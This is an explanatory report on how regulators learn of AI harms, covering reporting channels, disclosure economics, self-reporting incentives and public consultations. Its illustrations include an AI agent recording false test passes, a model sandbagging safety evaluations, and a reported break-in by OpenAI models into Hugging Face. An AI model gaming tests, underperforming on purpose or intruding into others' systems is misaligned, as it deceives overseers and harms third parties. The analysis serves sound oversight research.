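# How regulators find out about AI harms they cannot detect themselves

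## Why regulators depend on others for evidence about AI

Public bodies make and enforce rules for the companies that build or use artificial intelligence. A few of these bodies exist for that purpose, such as the European Union's AI Office, which oversees the companies that make general-purpose AI models. Most have older and wider jobs. A banking supervisor deals with AI when a lender uses it to score applicants, and an employment regulator deals with it when an employer uses it to sort job applications. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted only nine dedicated AI regulators. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticize the US federal government for continuing to apply laws written for other purposes and industries.

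The systems vary as much as the regulators, from narrow programs that produce one kind of score to frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier models" for the most capable general-purpose models, which cost a great deal to build and can power many different products. A frontier model can also work as an AI agent, which takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. For example, it might read a company's code, change it, run the tests and write up the result.

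Before a regulator can penalise a company or order a change, it has to know that harm occurred, that an AI system caused it, how often this happens and who is responsible. Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application. She was harmed only if she qualified for the loan. If she did, the cause may be the bank's scoring model, an error in her credit file or a loan officer's mistake. The responsible party could be the bank, the firm that sold it the scoring software, or the developer of a general-purpose model on which the software was built.

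To estimate how often a harm occurs, regulators need to divide the number of reports by the total number of uses or cases. Forty complaints about a chatbot indicate a much higher rate if 1,000 people used it than if 100 million did. Usually only the company has that total, and companies seldom publish it. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on what they disclose. The developers scored lowest on disclosing the effects of their models in use, with an average of 15%.

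### Why AI is hard to inspect

Many AI systems give a result without a reason that anyone can check. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), by the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, cites a joint statement in which federal regulators called many automated systems "black boxes" whose workings may be unclear even to the developer. Better models have not solved this problem. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic, a leading AI developer, warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

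The records that might settle a case are on the company's servers. NTIA quotes the policy researcher Alex Engler, who wrote in 2023 that many US agencies lack the authority to make companies keep their data, code and models, the authority to subpoena them, the technical ability to audit the systems, and the authority to set rules for their use. Retention matters because a subpoena is little use once the company has deleted the logs. A developer may also replace a model several times in the year that a complaint takes to reach an investigator, and nobody can run the disputed case again unless someone kept the old version.

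Regulators also have limited staff. The EU AI Office has about the widest powers of any AI regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to frontier models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) explains in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission puts the team at over 40 people in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 in the Office, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also reported that the Office had a budget of €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million with which the UK's AI Security Institute began.

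The Office pays for some of the expertise it lacks. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, has a contract to support the Office's methods for judging the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Although the Office has a legal right to look inside a model, its first formal step under its new powers was to ask the companies for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent these requests to model providers on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

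The AI Act, the EU law that the Office enforces, further limits what the Office can find out because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because of the exemption, the break-in fell into what *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a New York Times report, calls "a murky area for enforcement".

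### The channels

A channel is a route by which evidence of harm reaches a regulator. There are five main ones:

- In a listening session, a regulator or legislature invites people to describe their experience of AI.
- A complaint comes from someone who believes that a system wronged them, such as a rejected job applicant who writes to an employment regulator.
- A whistleblower is an insider, usually an employee, who discloses what the company has kept to itself.
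- A mandated audit is an examination of a system or company against stated criteria, which the law requires and which someone outside the responsible team carries out.
- An incident report is a company's own notice to the regulator that a particular kind of event has happened.

Regulators can also get evidence in two ways that depend less on anyone coming forward. Government staff or their contractors can test models directly, and academics, journalists and campaign groups study AI systems on their own initiative.

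Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify harm from a technology, partly because governments have limited resources. They also note that most of what outsiders know about a developer's practices comes from what the developer chooses to disclose. A regulator therefore usually needs evidence both from the people who encounter a system's effects and from the company that knows how the system was built and tested.

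### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer can look for problems itself or rely on others to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a paper on how the US Congress oversees federal agencies, named these approaches "police patrols" and "fire alarms", terms political scientists still use. Magazinnik summarises the argument in a set of MIT lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*. In a police patrol, the overseer reads documents, commissions studies, makes field observations and holds hearings. In a fire-alarm system, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch on its behalf, such as access to information and the right to challenge a decision in court. Legislators prefer fire alarms because other people bear most of the burden and the problems that surface are the ones voters care about. On this view, Congress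 may still have its agencies under control even if it seldom patrols.

The distinction between patrols and alarms also applies to most of the channels through which a regulator oversees an AI company, with the regulator in the role of Congress and the company in the role of the agency. Direct tests and audits are patrols, though the regulator may have someone else conduct them. Complaints and whistleblowing are alarms. Listening sessions combine the two, because the regulator goes looking for problems but can hear only about those the participants have noticed.

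Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, also count an agency's reports about itself as a fire alarm, and by the same reasoning a company's incident report is one. They describe a drawback of each source of information. Direct monitoring takes time and effort, and it loses some of the benefit of delegating the work to specialists. The agency has the information but may not want to share it. A knowledgeable third party takes little effort to consult but may have its own reasons to mislead. They argue that an informant can always lie, so the overseer has to judge whether the informant has a motive to do so.

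That theory is about whether people will report what they know. It assumes that somebody has the information, which was a fair assumption for Congress in 1984. A farmers' lobby can tell when a new rule costs its members money. But a woman whose bank turned her down can't see the files of the applicants it accepted, so she may not know that anything went wrong. People can't report a harm they haven't noticed, however honest they are and however easy the regulator makes reporting.

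### The reporting chain

For a regulator to learn of a harm, someone has to notice it, attribute it to an AI system and report it, and the regulator has to understand the report correctly. Cases drop out at every step. The figures below are invented to show how the losses multiply.

In the first example, a bank's model wrongly refuses 1,000 loans. Thirty percent of the applicants notice that the refusal was wrong, and 20% of those suspect an AI system. Ten percent of that group report it, and the regulator correctly understands half of the reports.

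In the second example, an AI agent writes software for a company and has to make each program pass a test. On 1,000 occasions, a program fails and the agent records a pass. A pass is what the engineers hoped to see, so they notice only 1% of these false passes. They blame the agent for half of those and an ordinary bug for the rest. The last two rates are the same as for the bank.

| Step | Wrongful loan refusals | Falsified test results |
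|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed | 300 | 10 |
| Attributed to AI | 60 | 5 |
| Reported | 6 | 0.5 |
| Correctly understood | 3 | 0.25 |

The regulator ends up with three usable reports about the bank, and an average of one for every 4,000 falsified tests. Three reports look like a minor problem, and the regulator cannot tell from them that there were 997 other cases.

The table also gives a rough idea of which fixes are worth making. A duty to report does little when people rarely notice the problem. If a new law got every suspected case reported, the regulator would understand 30 of the loan cases, ten times as many as before, but only 2.5 of the falsified tests. If the engineers instead noticed every falsification and the other rates stayed the same, the regulator would understand 25 of the falsified tests.

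An absence of reports is also decent evidence that the bank has not wrongly refused people, but it is almost no evidence that the agent has not falsified tests. Lupia and McCubbins describe learning with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and the rule also applies when no reports arrive. Suppose the regulator starts with even odds that the 1,000 cases exist or that there are none, and treats each case as independent. If the bank had wrongly refused 1,000 people, the chance that no usable report got through would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. A regulator that hears nothing should therefore lower its suspicion from 50% to about 5%. For the falsified tests, the chance of hearing nothing is about 78%, so the regulator should lower its suspicion only from 50% to 44%.

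Real cases aren't independent, because refused applicants talk to one another and a single engineer who reads the right log might uncover every falsified test at once. A real regulator also doesn't know its own rates, so it can't do this calculation with confidence.

### Visible harm and subtle misbehaviour

The two examples illustrate visible harm and subtle misbehaviour. Visible harm is harm that an affected person can notice and connect to an AI system, such as when a driverless car hits a cyclist or a shop refuses to pay a refund that its chatbot promised. Subtle misbehaviour is conduct by a model that goes against its developer's or user's intent and that no affected person is likely to notice. Examples include the agent that records a false pass and a model that gives worse answers in a safety test than it is able to, so that its score understates what it could help someone do.

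The distinction between the two isn't sharp, and the loan refusals are a borderline case because applicants notice a refusal but few can tell when it was wrongful. Sometimes people can make a harm visible by comparing their experiences. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) describes a group of video creators who documented that YouTube appeared to stop paying for videos with LGBTQ-related words in the title, where a single creator would have seen only a drop in income.

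Some harm fits neither term. The same survey mentions an audit in which Australia's competition regulator found that the hotel site Trivago's rankings misled consumers. Travellers could hardly have spotted this themselves, so it took an audit to find it, yet nothing suggests that the software was working against its owner's intentions.

### The toolbox in 2023

The Brookings survey records how regulators approached the problem before most of the current rules on frontier models existed. It lists five tools that apply to different steps of the chain.

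Transparency rules help people to notice a harm and attribute it. For example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender's legal duty to explain a refusal also applies when an algorithm makes the decision. Such rules require little work from the agency, but if they are loosely worded, a company can pick the statistics that make it look good. With an audit, the regulator doesn't have to wait for a victim to notice and attribute a harm, or trust the developer's account. Audits range from a review of documents to a full technical inspection. The deeper ones find more, but they need data scientists and secure computers that many agencies don't have.

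Brookings' third tool was the regulatory sandbox, an often voluntary arrangement in which a company shares a system with the regulator while still developing it. The fourth was the private assurance industry, made up of firms that monitor and audit AI systems for a fee and so depend on AI developers for their income. The last was complaints and whistleblowers. Brookings warned that individuals often cannot recognise that an algorithm has treated them unfairly. Engineers inside the company are much better placed to notice.

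Nearly all of the survey's examples are systems that judge people or rank content, and they cause harm while running the way their owners chose. The survey doesn't cover models that work against their owner's instructions, and its five tools don't include compulsory incident reports. Less than two years later, Bommasani and colleagues recommended such reporting to California, arguing that it can reveal harms that regulators didn't think to list in advance. They added that a company can report an event accurately only if it can monitor for it.

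## Theory: when a company will tell a regulator what it knows

The company that runs an AI system often has the best evidence of what went wrong with it, but giving that evidence to a regulator can bring fines, lawsuits and bad press. Since about 1980, economists have studied when a firm will reveal bad news anyway. Most of them were writing about sellers and investors, but their arguments apply fairly well to regulators, and legal scholars have extended them to companies that break the law.

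### Why silence can give a company away

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives the most hopeful answer. In one of its examples, a salesman chooses what to tell buyers about a product. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so withholding it doesn't help him. According to teaching slides from Duke University (2025), Sanford Grossman independently reached the same result that year.

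Suppose three AI developers have each tested a model for safety, with scores of 90, 60 and 30 out of 100. The regulator knows the three scores but not which developer got which. The lower it believes a developer's score to be, the more often it inspects that developer, so each developer wants to look as safe as possible. A developer can publish its score or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one.

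If nobody publishes, the regulator's best guess for each developer is the average, 60. The developer with 90 does better by publishing. The other two then average 45, so the developer with 60 publishes as well, and the regulator can work out that the last one scored 30. Economists call this unravelling. It works with any number of firms, because the best firm still silent always gains by publishing. Harbaugh and To (2005) explain that a firm has to disclose even mediocre or bad news so that nobody suspects something worse.

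If real companies behaved like this, a regulator would hardly need reporting laws. It could announce that it would treat silence as bad news, and wait. But according to the slides from Duke University, the argument works only if disclosure costs nothing, the firm always has the information, and its audience knows that it does. Even a modest cost can stop the process. Suppose that publishing test results helps competitors, and that this is as bad for a developer as losing 20 points. The developer with 90 still publishes, since it ends up with the equivalent of 70 instead of 60. The developer with 60 would end up with 40 if it published, so it stays silent and gets 45.

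The audience must also be able to check what a firm discloses, and regulators often can't. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a study of how US agencies get information from the industries they oversee, recounts that the drug company Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to market a medicine called Oraflex. The medicine had reportedly caused about 50 deaths in the United States by the time Lilly withdrew it.

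Firms with good news don't always behave as the theory predicts either. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites a study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. In another study, the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings didn't disclose them. A regulator that assumed every silent firm was hiding bad news would misjudge firms like these.

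### When nobody knows what the company knows

With AI, the regulator often can't tell whether a company has the information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but wouldn't change the firm's future earnings. If investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, they can no longer be sure that a silent manager is hiding bad news.

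Suppose there are now many developers, equally likely to have a model worth 90, 60 or 30, and only half of them have run the test. Out of every six developers, three haven't tested and have nothing to publish, and their models are worth 60 on average. One has tested and found that its model is worth 30. If those four stay silent, their models average 52.5. The two developers whose tests showed 90 and 60 publish, since both results are above 52.5. The developer whose test showed 30 stays silent, and the regulator values its model at 52.5.

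A developer can hide a low score more easily when fewer developers run the test. If only one in ten ran it, the silent group would average almost 59, and a silent developer with a 30 would look nearly normal. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), a paper on the same problem, explains that disclosure is only partial because investors can't tell managers who know nothing from those who are hiding something.

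A regulator that hears nothing from a developer about falsified test results is in the same position as those investors. The developer may have found some in its agents' logs and kept quiet, or it may never have read the logs. Coglianese and colleagues note that silence is hard to punish because a firm that disclosed nothing may have had nothing to disclose. The regulator could remove the doubt, for example by making developers state which logs they have checked and when. Silence should then be stronger evidence that a developer is withholding something, although the theory doesn't guarantee it. Ebert and Schneider (2017) asked whether firms voluntarily disclose more when investors are better informed, and concluded that there is no simple answer.

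### The price of reporting

Unravelling depends on what an audience infers from silence. A company that has broken a rule also has to weigh the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, study a regulator that catches only some violations and lets companies turn themselves in. In the simplest version, a company reports when

r < p × F

where r is the total cost of reporting, p is the chance that the regulator would otherwise find out, and F is the penalty if it does.

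SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents and sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million. If a developer thinks the state has a 2% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected penalty for not reporting is 0.02 × $1 million, or $20,000. The developer reports only if reporting costs less than that. A few days of lawyers' and engineers' time could cost that much, and any lawsuits or lost customers would add to it. To make a $100,000 report worthwhile, California would have to raise the chance of discovery above 10% or the penalty above $5 million.

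A large fine does not deter a company if the regulator has no means of detection, because p × F is zero when p is zero. In the invented examples of the loan refusals and the falsified software tests, the regulator received usable reports from outsiders about 0.3% of the refusals and 0.025% of the falsified tests. If the regulator had no other source, the expected fine under a $1 million penalty would be only $3,000 for a single refusal and $250 for a single falsified test. Staying silent becomes riskier as the conduct is repeated. Over 1,000 falsified tests, the chance of at least one usable report is about 22%, so the expected fine for hiding the whole pattern is about $220,000.

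Self-reports therefore can't replace the other channels. Audits, whistleblowers and the government's own tests all raise p, and they can prompt reports even in a year when they find nothing. Self-reporting also saves the regulator the expense of detecting the companies that come forward. Kaplow and Shavell add that a company that reports swaps an uncertain penalty for a certain one, which reduces its risk.

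### Reasons not to look

The reporting condition assumes that the company knows about the violation. Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that penalties can discourage a company from finding out.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) restates the argument. It concerns wrongdoing by employees, for which US law can hold a company liable even if the employee broke company policy. A company can make wrongdoing harder, for example with strict controls on cash. It can also monitor its staff, investigate them and report what it finds. Doing so deters some violations, which saves the company the penalties for them, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the violations that still happen.

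Suppose a developer's AI agents commit ten violations a year, the penalty for each is $1 million, and the regulator discovers 2% of them. The developer expects to pay $200,000 a year. Now suppose that keeping full logs and having staff read them would prevent four of the violations but leave a written record of the other six, raising their chance of discovery to 20%. The developer would then expect to pay 6 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $1.2 million a year. The public would be better off, but the developer would be $1 million a year worse off, even before paying staff to read the logs. Monitoring would save it money only if the chance of discovery for the remaining six stayed below about 3.3%.

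A higher fine makes this worse. At $10 million per violation, the same monitoring would cost the developer an extra $10 million a year in expected penalties. Raising F encourages a company to report what it already knows, but can also discourage it from learning more.

Teaching notes from the Kellogg School of Management show that a duty to disclose can have a similar effect even without a fine. Suppose the developers again have models worth 90, 60 or 30, but the law makes every developer that runs the test publish the result, and the regulator assumes 60 for any that hasn't run it. A developer that tests will then end up at 60 on average, the same as if it hadn't tested, so if the test costs anything, it is better off not running it. When publication is voluntary and half the developers test, a developer that tests ends up with 90, 60 or, by hiding a bad result, 52.5. That averages 67.5,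 while a developer that doesn't test gets 52.5. In this model, a developer has a reason to test only because it can hide a bad result.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal obligation to disclose safety tests may deter some frontier developers from testing rigorously, though they give no example of a developer that cut back for this reason. Developers also have commercial reasons to test, since customers want software that works.

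### Duties, leniency and safe harbours

One remedy is to require companies to look for violations. Arlen and Kraakman favour high penalties that the law reduces for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that did all three would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. If each violation does $50,000 of harm and the regulator detects one in five, the company pays $250,000 for the one detected and nothing for the other four. Its average payment per violation is therefore $50,000, equal to the harm.

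A duty to monitor works only if the regulator can tell whether the company carried it out. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that such duties are hard to specify and expensive to administer. For an AI agent, someone would have to decide how much of the log a developer must read and what counts as a suspicious entry. The developer knows far more about both than the regulator.

Another remedy is leniency for companies that come forward. By the mid-1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Justice Department's antitrust division had said they would generally not bring criminal charges against companies that took proper steps to deter, report and correct violations. At least 18 states had passed some form of privilege for environmental audits, which can keep a company's own audit report out of evidence. Arlen and Kraakman thought that neither these privileges nor the federal sentencing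 guidelines, which reduce penalties for companies with compliance programmes, gave companies adequate reason to monitor and report.

The best evidence that leniency can work comes from an EPA amnesty that Coglianese and colleagues describe. US law already required chemical companies to hand over their studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day. The agency then waived penalties for five years for companies that came forward, and received 11,000 old studies that the legal duty and fines had not brought in. Some companies said the rules had been unclear. The number received doesn't show how many studies stayed in company files after the amnesty.

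The EPA also reportedly tried to use leniency to overcome companies' reluctance to look for their own violations. It offered owners of large animal feedlots amnesty for any clean-air violations that pollution monitors revealed, if the owners installed the monitors.

A safe harbour is a legal promise, made in advance, to waive or reduce the penalty for a company that reports in good faith. It lowers r in the reporting condition. Suppose a report would cost a developer $100,000, of which $90,000 is the penalty for the incident it reveals. With a safe harbour that waives the penalty, the cost falls to $10,000, and the developer reports even if the chance of discovery is only 2%. Kolt and colleagues recommend safe harbours for AI developers, together with sanctions for false reports. A safe harbour covers only legal penalties, so a developer that reports may still lose customers.

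Leniency also weakens accountability. People harmed by an incident may see nobody punished, and Angelucci and Han observe that corporate reporting schemes often shield the employees involved as well as the company. Arlen and Kraakman worry that a company that escapes liability by behaving properly doesn't bear the full cost of its business, and so does too much of it. A developer with complete immunity for reported incidents might release an agent sooner than it would if it had to pay for the damage.

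Reducing the fine for companies that report themselves can weaken deterrence only slightly if the discount is the right size. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 2%, a company that stays silent faces an expected fine of $20,000. With no other reporting costs, it would rather report and pay $19,000, so the violation still costs it almost as much as before. A $19,000 penalty would be hard to defend in public when the statute allows $1 million, but full immunity is even harder to justify because it reduces the expected legal penalty to zero. A regulator can limit the loss of deterrence by reserving leniency for companies that report before it has heard from anyone else, and by keeping the heavy penalty for concealment.

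### Breaking an industry's silence

Information from one firm often helps a regulator control that firm's competitors too. If one developer shows that it can search all its agents' logs cheaply, the regulator can require every developer to do the same. Firms may therefore all prefer that none of them shares such information. Coglianese and colleagues illustrate the problem with two games between firms A and B. In each pair of numbers, A's payoff comes first.

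| | Both silent | Only A reveals | Only B reveals | Both reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with equal interests | 10, 10 | 8, 0 | 0, 8 | 6, 6 |
| B gains from revealing | 10, 10 | 8, 0 | 0, 11 | 4, 6 |

When the firms have equal interests, both do best if both stay silent, and they will stay silent as long as each trusts the other. In the other game, B does better by revealing whatever A does. A expects this and reveals too, because it then gets 4 instead of 0. Even firms with equal interests may reveal if each suspects that the other stands to gain from revealing. The regulator can also change the payoffs. If B would get only 9 by being the only one to reveal, a favour worth two more points is enough to make revealing the better choice.

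Something like this happened in the 1970s, when aerosol makers opposed a ban on CFCs, propellant gases that damage the ozone layer. But one of them, S.C. Johnson Wax, announced that it would stop using CFCs. It had developed water-based propellants 20 years earlier and used CFCs in only a small fraction of its aerosols, so a ban would hurt its competitors more. The announcement also showed the government that a ban was feasible. An AI developer that already monitors its agents closely might have a similar reason to support a rule requiring all developers to do so.

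A firm that talks to regulators risks retaliation. A former executive of a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues about "trash talking" after the firm cooperated, and about competitors who tried to delay its new construction. The researchers therefore prefer private calls and meetings to public hearings, where everyone can see who said what. They also advise regulators to look for a willing source before issuing legal demands. Such demands can be politically unpopular, and the regulator has to know what to ask for and can seldom tell whether the answer is complete.

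The US Food and Drug Administration learned this when it tried to regulate tobacco in the 1990s. Its laboratory staff spent weeks looking for a source of added nicotine in cigarettes and found nothing useful. The agency got much more information from industry insiders and from patent applications in which tobacco companies had boasted of their methods for controlling nicotine.

When a company talks to a regulator privately, the public can't see what the regulator gave in return. Coglianese and colleagues accept that relying on a single firm can bias a regulator, and recommend checking each source against others. This will be difficult with frontier AI because there are few developers and often only one company has the logs of an incident.

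### Where AI companies differ

Most of these models treat a company as a single decision-maker that weighs everything in money. Arlen and Kraakman explicitly assume that companies set their policies to maximise profit. Even on that assumption, the $20,000 in the SB 53 example would hardly matter to a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Its reputation is worth far more, but it isn't obvious whether protecting that reputation would lead the company to tell the regulator or stay silent.

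Kolt and colleagues list reputational damage among developers' reasons not to report. But a frontier developer may deal with the same few offices for years, and Coglianese and colleagues argue that a firm in this position gains credibility if it sometimes provides information against its own interest. The regulator is then more likely to believe the firm when it says a proposed rule won't work.

Some news is also hard to classify as good or bad. A developer that reveals its agent broke into another company's system admits to poor control, but it also advertises a very capable model. Considerations like these may help explain why some developers volunteered information about agent incidents in 2026, which the simple reporting condition would not predict. Volunteered information is still selective, because the firms most willing to provide it tend to have something favourable to show.

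Arlen's argument also needs some adjustment for AI agents, because monitoring deters employees partly through their fear of losing their jobs, and an agent has no job to lose. Monitoring an agent helps mainly when the developer uses the findings to retrain or restrict it. A developer that doesn't know how to fix a fault has even less reason to monitor for it.

The biggest difference may be the staff. A company can keep a secret only if everyone who knows it stays quiet, and some people who work on AI favour openness on principle. But Coglianese and colleagues point out that an employee who talks can expect to lose their job and struggle to find another in the industry. Even so, a small chance of each person talking adds up when many people know. If 50 engineers know about an incident and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is about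 40%, and the expected cost of silence under SB 53 is about $400,000. If only one engineer knows, the expected cost is $10,000.

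## Testimony: listening sessions, hearings and public comments

A regulator can publicly ask people what they have seen, without waiting for a company or one of its engineers to come forward. Listening sessions, legislative hearings and calls for written comments are all ways to do this, but they differ in who gets to speak and in what officials must do with the answers.

A listening session can be a small roundtable or a large online meeting. Australia's industry department held a dozen such events during its 2023 consultation on responsible AI. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) count 345 people at an online town hall and 204 at eleven smaller roundtables. The department released no details about the participants, so outsiders can't tell how many had harms to report or products to sell. Officials usually don't have to reply formally to people who take part in listening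 sessions.

A legislative committee chooses its witnesses, questions them and keeps a public record, but it does not have to act on what it hears. Speakers often have very little time. *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (CalMatters, 2025) includes the transcript of a California hearing on SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, when it was still a bill. The committee heard two witnesses on each side for two minutes each. Everyone else could give only their name, organisation and position on the bill.

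Anyone can answer a call for written comments. A US agency generally has to issue one before it makes a binding rule. It publishes the proposal, posts the comments online and considers them before it finishes the rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored them. Levin (2025) notes that the Supreme Court now treats the duty to consider and respond to comments as part of the procedure itself. An agency has no such duty when it requests information before proposing a rule. In the European Union, the first chance to comment is a "call for evidence", a step that dates to 2021 according to *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026).

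### Who takes part

Aaronson and Moreno sorted the published responses to three government consultations on AI. The American one was about models with publicly downloadable weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

| Respondents | United States, 2024 | Australia, 2023 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 161 | 1 |
| Companies | 30 | 106 | 18 |
| Universities and research groups | 25 | 66 | 42 |
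| Non-profits | 17 | 65 | 3 |
| Trade associations | 9 | 30 | no separate count |
| Government | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Other | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 326 | 447 | 73 |

The Colombian figures aren't quite comparable, because the form there asked people which sector they worked in. Even so, the mix of respondents depends heavily on how a government asks and whom its announcement reaches. None of the three governments advertised widely, and in each country far less than 1% of the population responded.

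The White House got a much bigger response in 2025, when it requested information for its AI Action Plan. In a statement, the White House (2025) said it wanted to hear about policy priorities from interested parties "including academia, industry groups, private sector organizations", and state, local and tribal governments. It received 10,068 submissions, 9,313 of them from individuals. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by a US think tank, found that about 95% of the individuals wrote about AI and copyright, many of them about the effects on artists. IFP described over 90% of the individual submissions as extremely short and non-substantive, and looked for policy ideas in the 721 from organisations.

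*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two nearly identical letters to a federal agency. One writer is an artist in the animation industry and the other owns a small business with clients in entertainment. Both say that AI companies took their work without consent or payment and now compete with them for the same clients. Tran and colleagues excluded duplicates like these from their analysis, along with comments under two pages, and kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments collected. This filter is a sensible way to find policy ideas, but an agency that used it to look for harm would lose most of its first-hand accounts.

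Frontier developers have the best information, but IFP found that their submissions concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement and avoided discussing evidence of risks. This fits the theory that a company has little reason to volunteer bad news, although the White House had not asked for such evidence.

### Who is heard

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee published the best-known study of influence in US rulemaking in 2006. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) summarises it as finding that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules. Tran and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage, and that later studies had more data.

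Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it didn't change the binding text in response. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect the rule in court. So a business cited throughout an agency's explanation of a rule may have had little effect on the rule itself.

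Fan and Yao studied individual requirements, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor, in rules proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA changed 69.0% of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But the difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive among requirements within the same rule, so the overall difference may only show that contentious rules attract both comments and revisions. Most of the revised requirements had drawn no comments. Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality mainly arises earlier, when people need the resources to work out which requirement affects them and how to contest it.

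All of these studies measure changes to rules, so they would miss a comment that taught an agency about a harm without changing the rule. Still, what regulators say they want is discouraging for ordinary witnesses. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued data and technical recommendations, and someone who never heard back after a screening program processed their job application has neither. *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* argues that ordinary people have a voice in rulemaking only through organised pressure campaigns, if they have one at all.

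Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in each comment submitted to AI consultations. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. By this measure, businesses don't overwhelm agencies with technical material. But the count doesn't measure how much companies revealed about their models, because a company's description of its own unpublished test results would not add to it.

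Hearings tilt more towards industry because a committee invites so few people. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people gave 15 hours of testimony, and they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The last hearing was devoted to insiders' perspectives, which shows that a committee can choose to invite people who know a company from the inside.

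### Invented witnesses

Officials also have to check whether comments come from the people named on them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal in the names of real people, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million opposing it under invented names.

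Those campaigns relied on stock text and automation. A language model can give every fake commenter a different story. The evidence on whether this is happening is mixed. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that an AI-text detector classified 131 of 144 comments from two FCC proceedings as fully human and two as fully AI-written. But the commenters were mainly companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, and the institute warns that flooding is more likely where volume can imitate public support. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report of this kind of flooding, in which large volumes of comments on energy projects and green regulations were often written with the help of AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) is a bill to help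 agencies handle mass and computer-generated comments without discouraging mass comments in general.

Honest commenters also use language models. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants drafted comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education, but it didn't improve their understanding of the policy. A well-written comment is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that its author understands the subject.

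Fabrication matters more for reports of harm than for policy arguments. An agency can judge an argument about copyright law on its merits, whoever wrote it, but an animator's account of losing work is evidence only if the animator is real. To use such accounts, an agency would have to contact at least a sample of the people who sent them, and few agencies have the staff to do that for thousands of comments.

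### The California hearing of 10 August 2026

Nearly three weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on frontier AI and cybersecurity. The agenda in California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) gave OpenAI and Anthropic 50 minutes between them, the state's emergency services office and the security company Palo Alto Networks 40, a national laboratory 15, and the public five. It listed nobody from Hugging Face. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) shows no comments from the public before the chair, short of time, adjourned the hearing.

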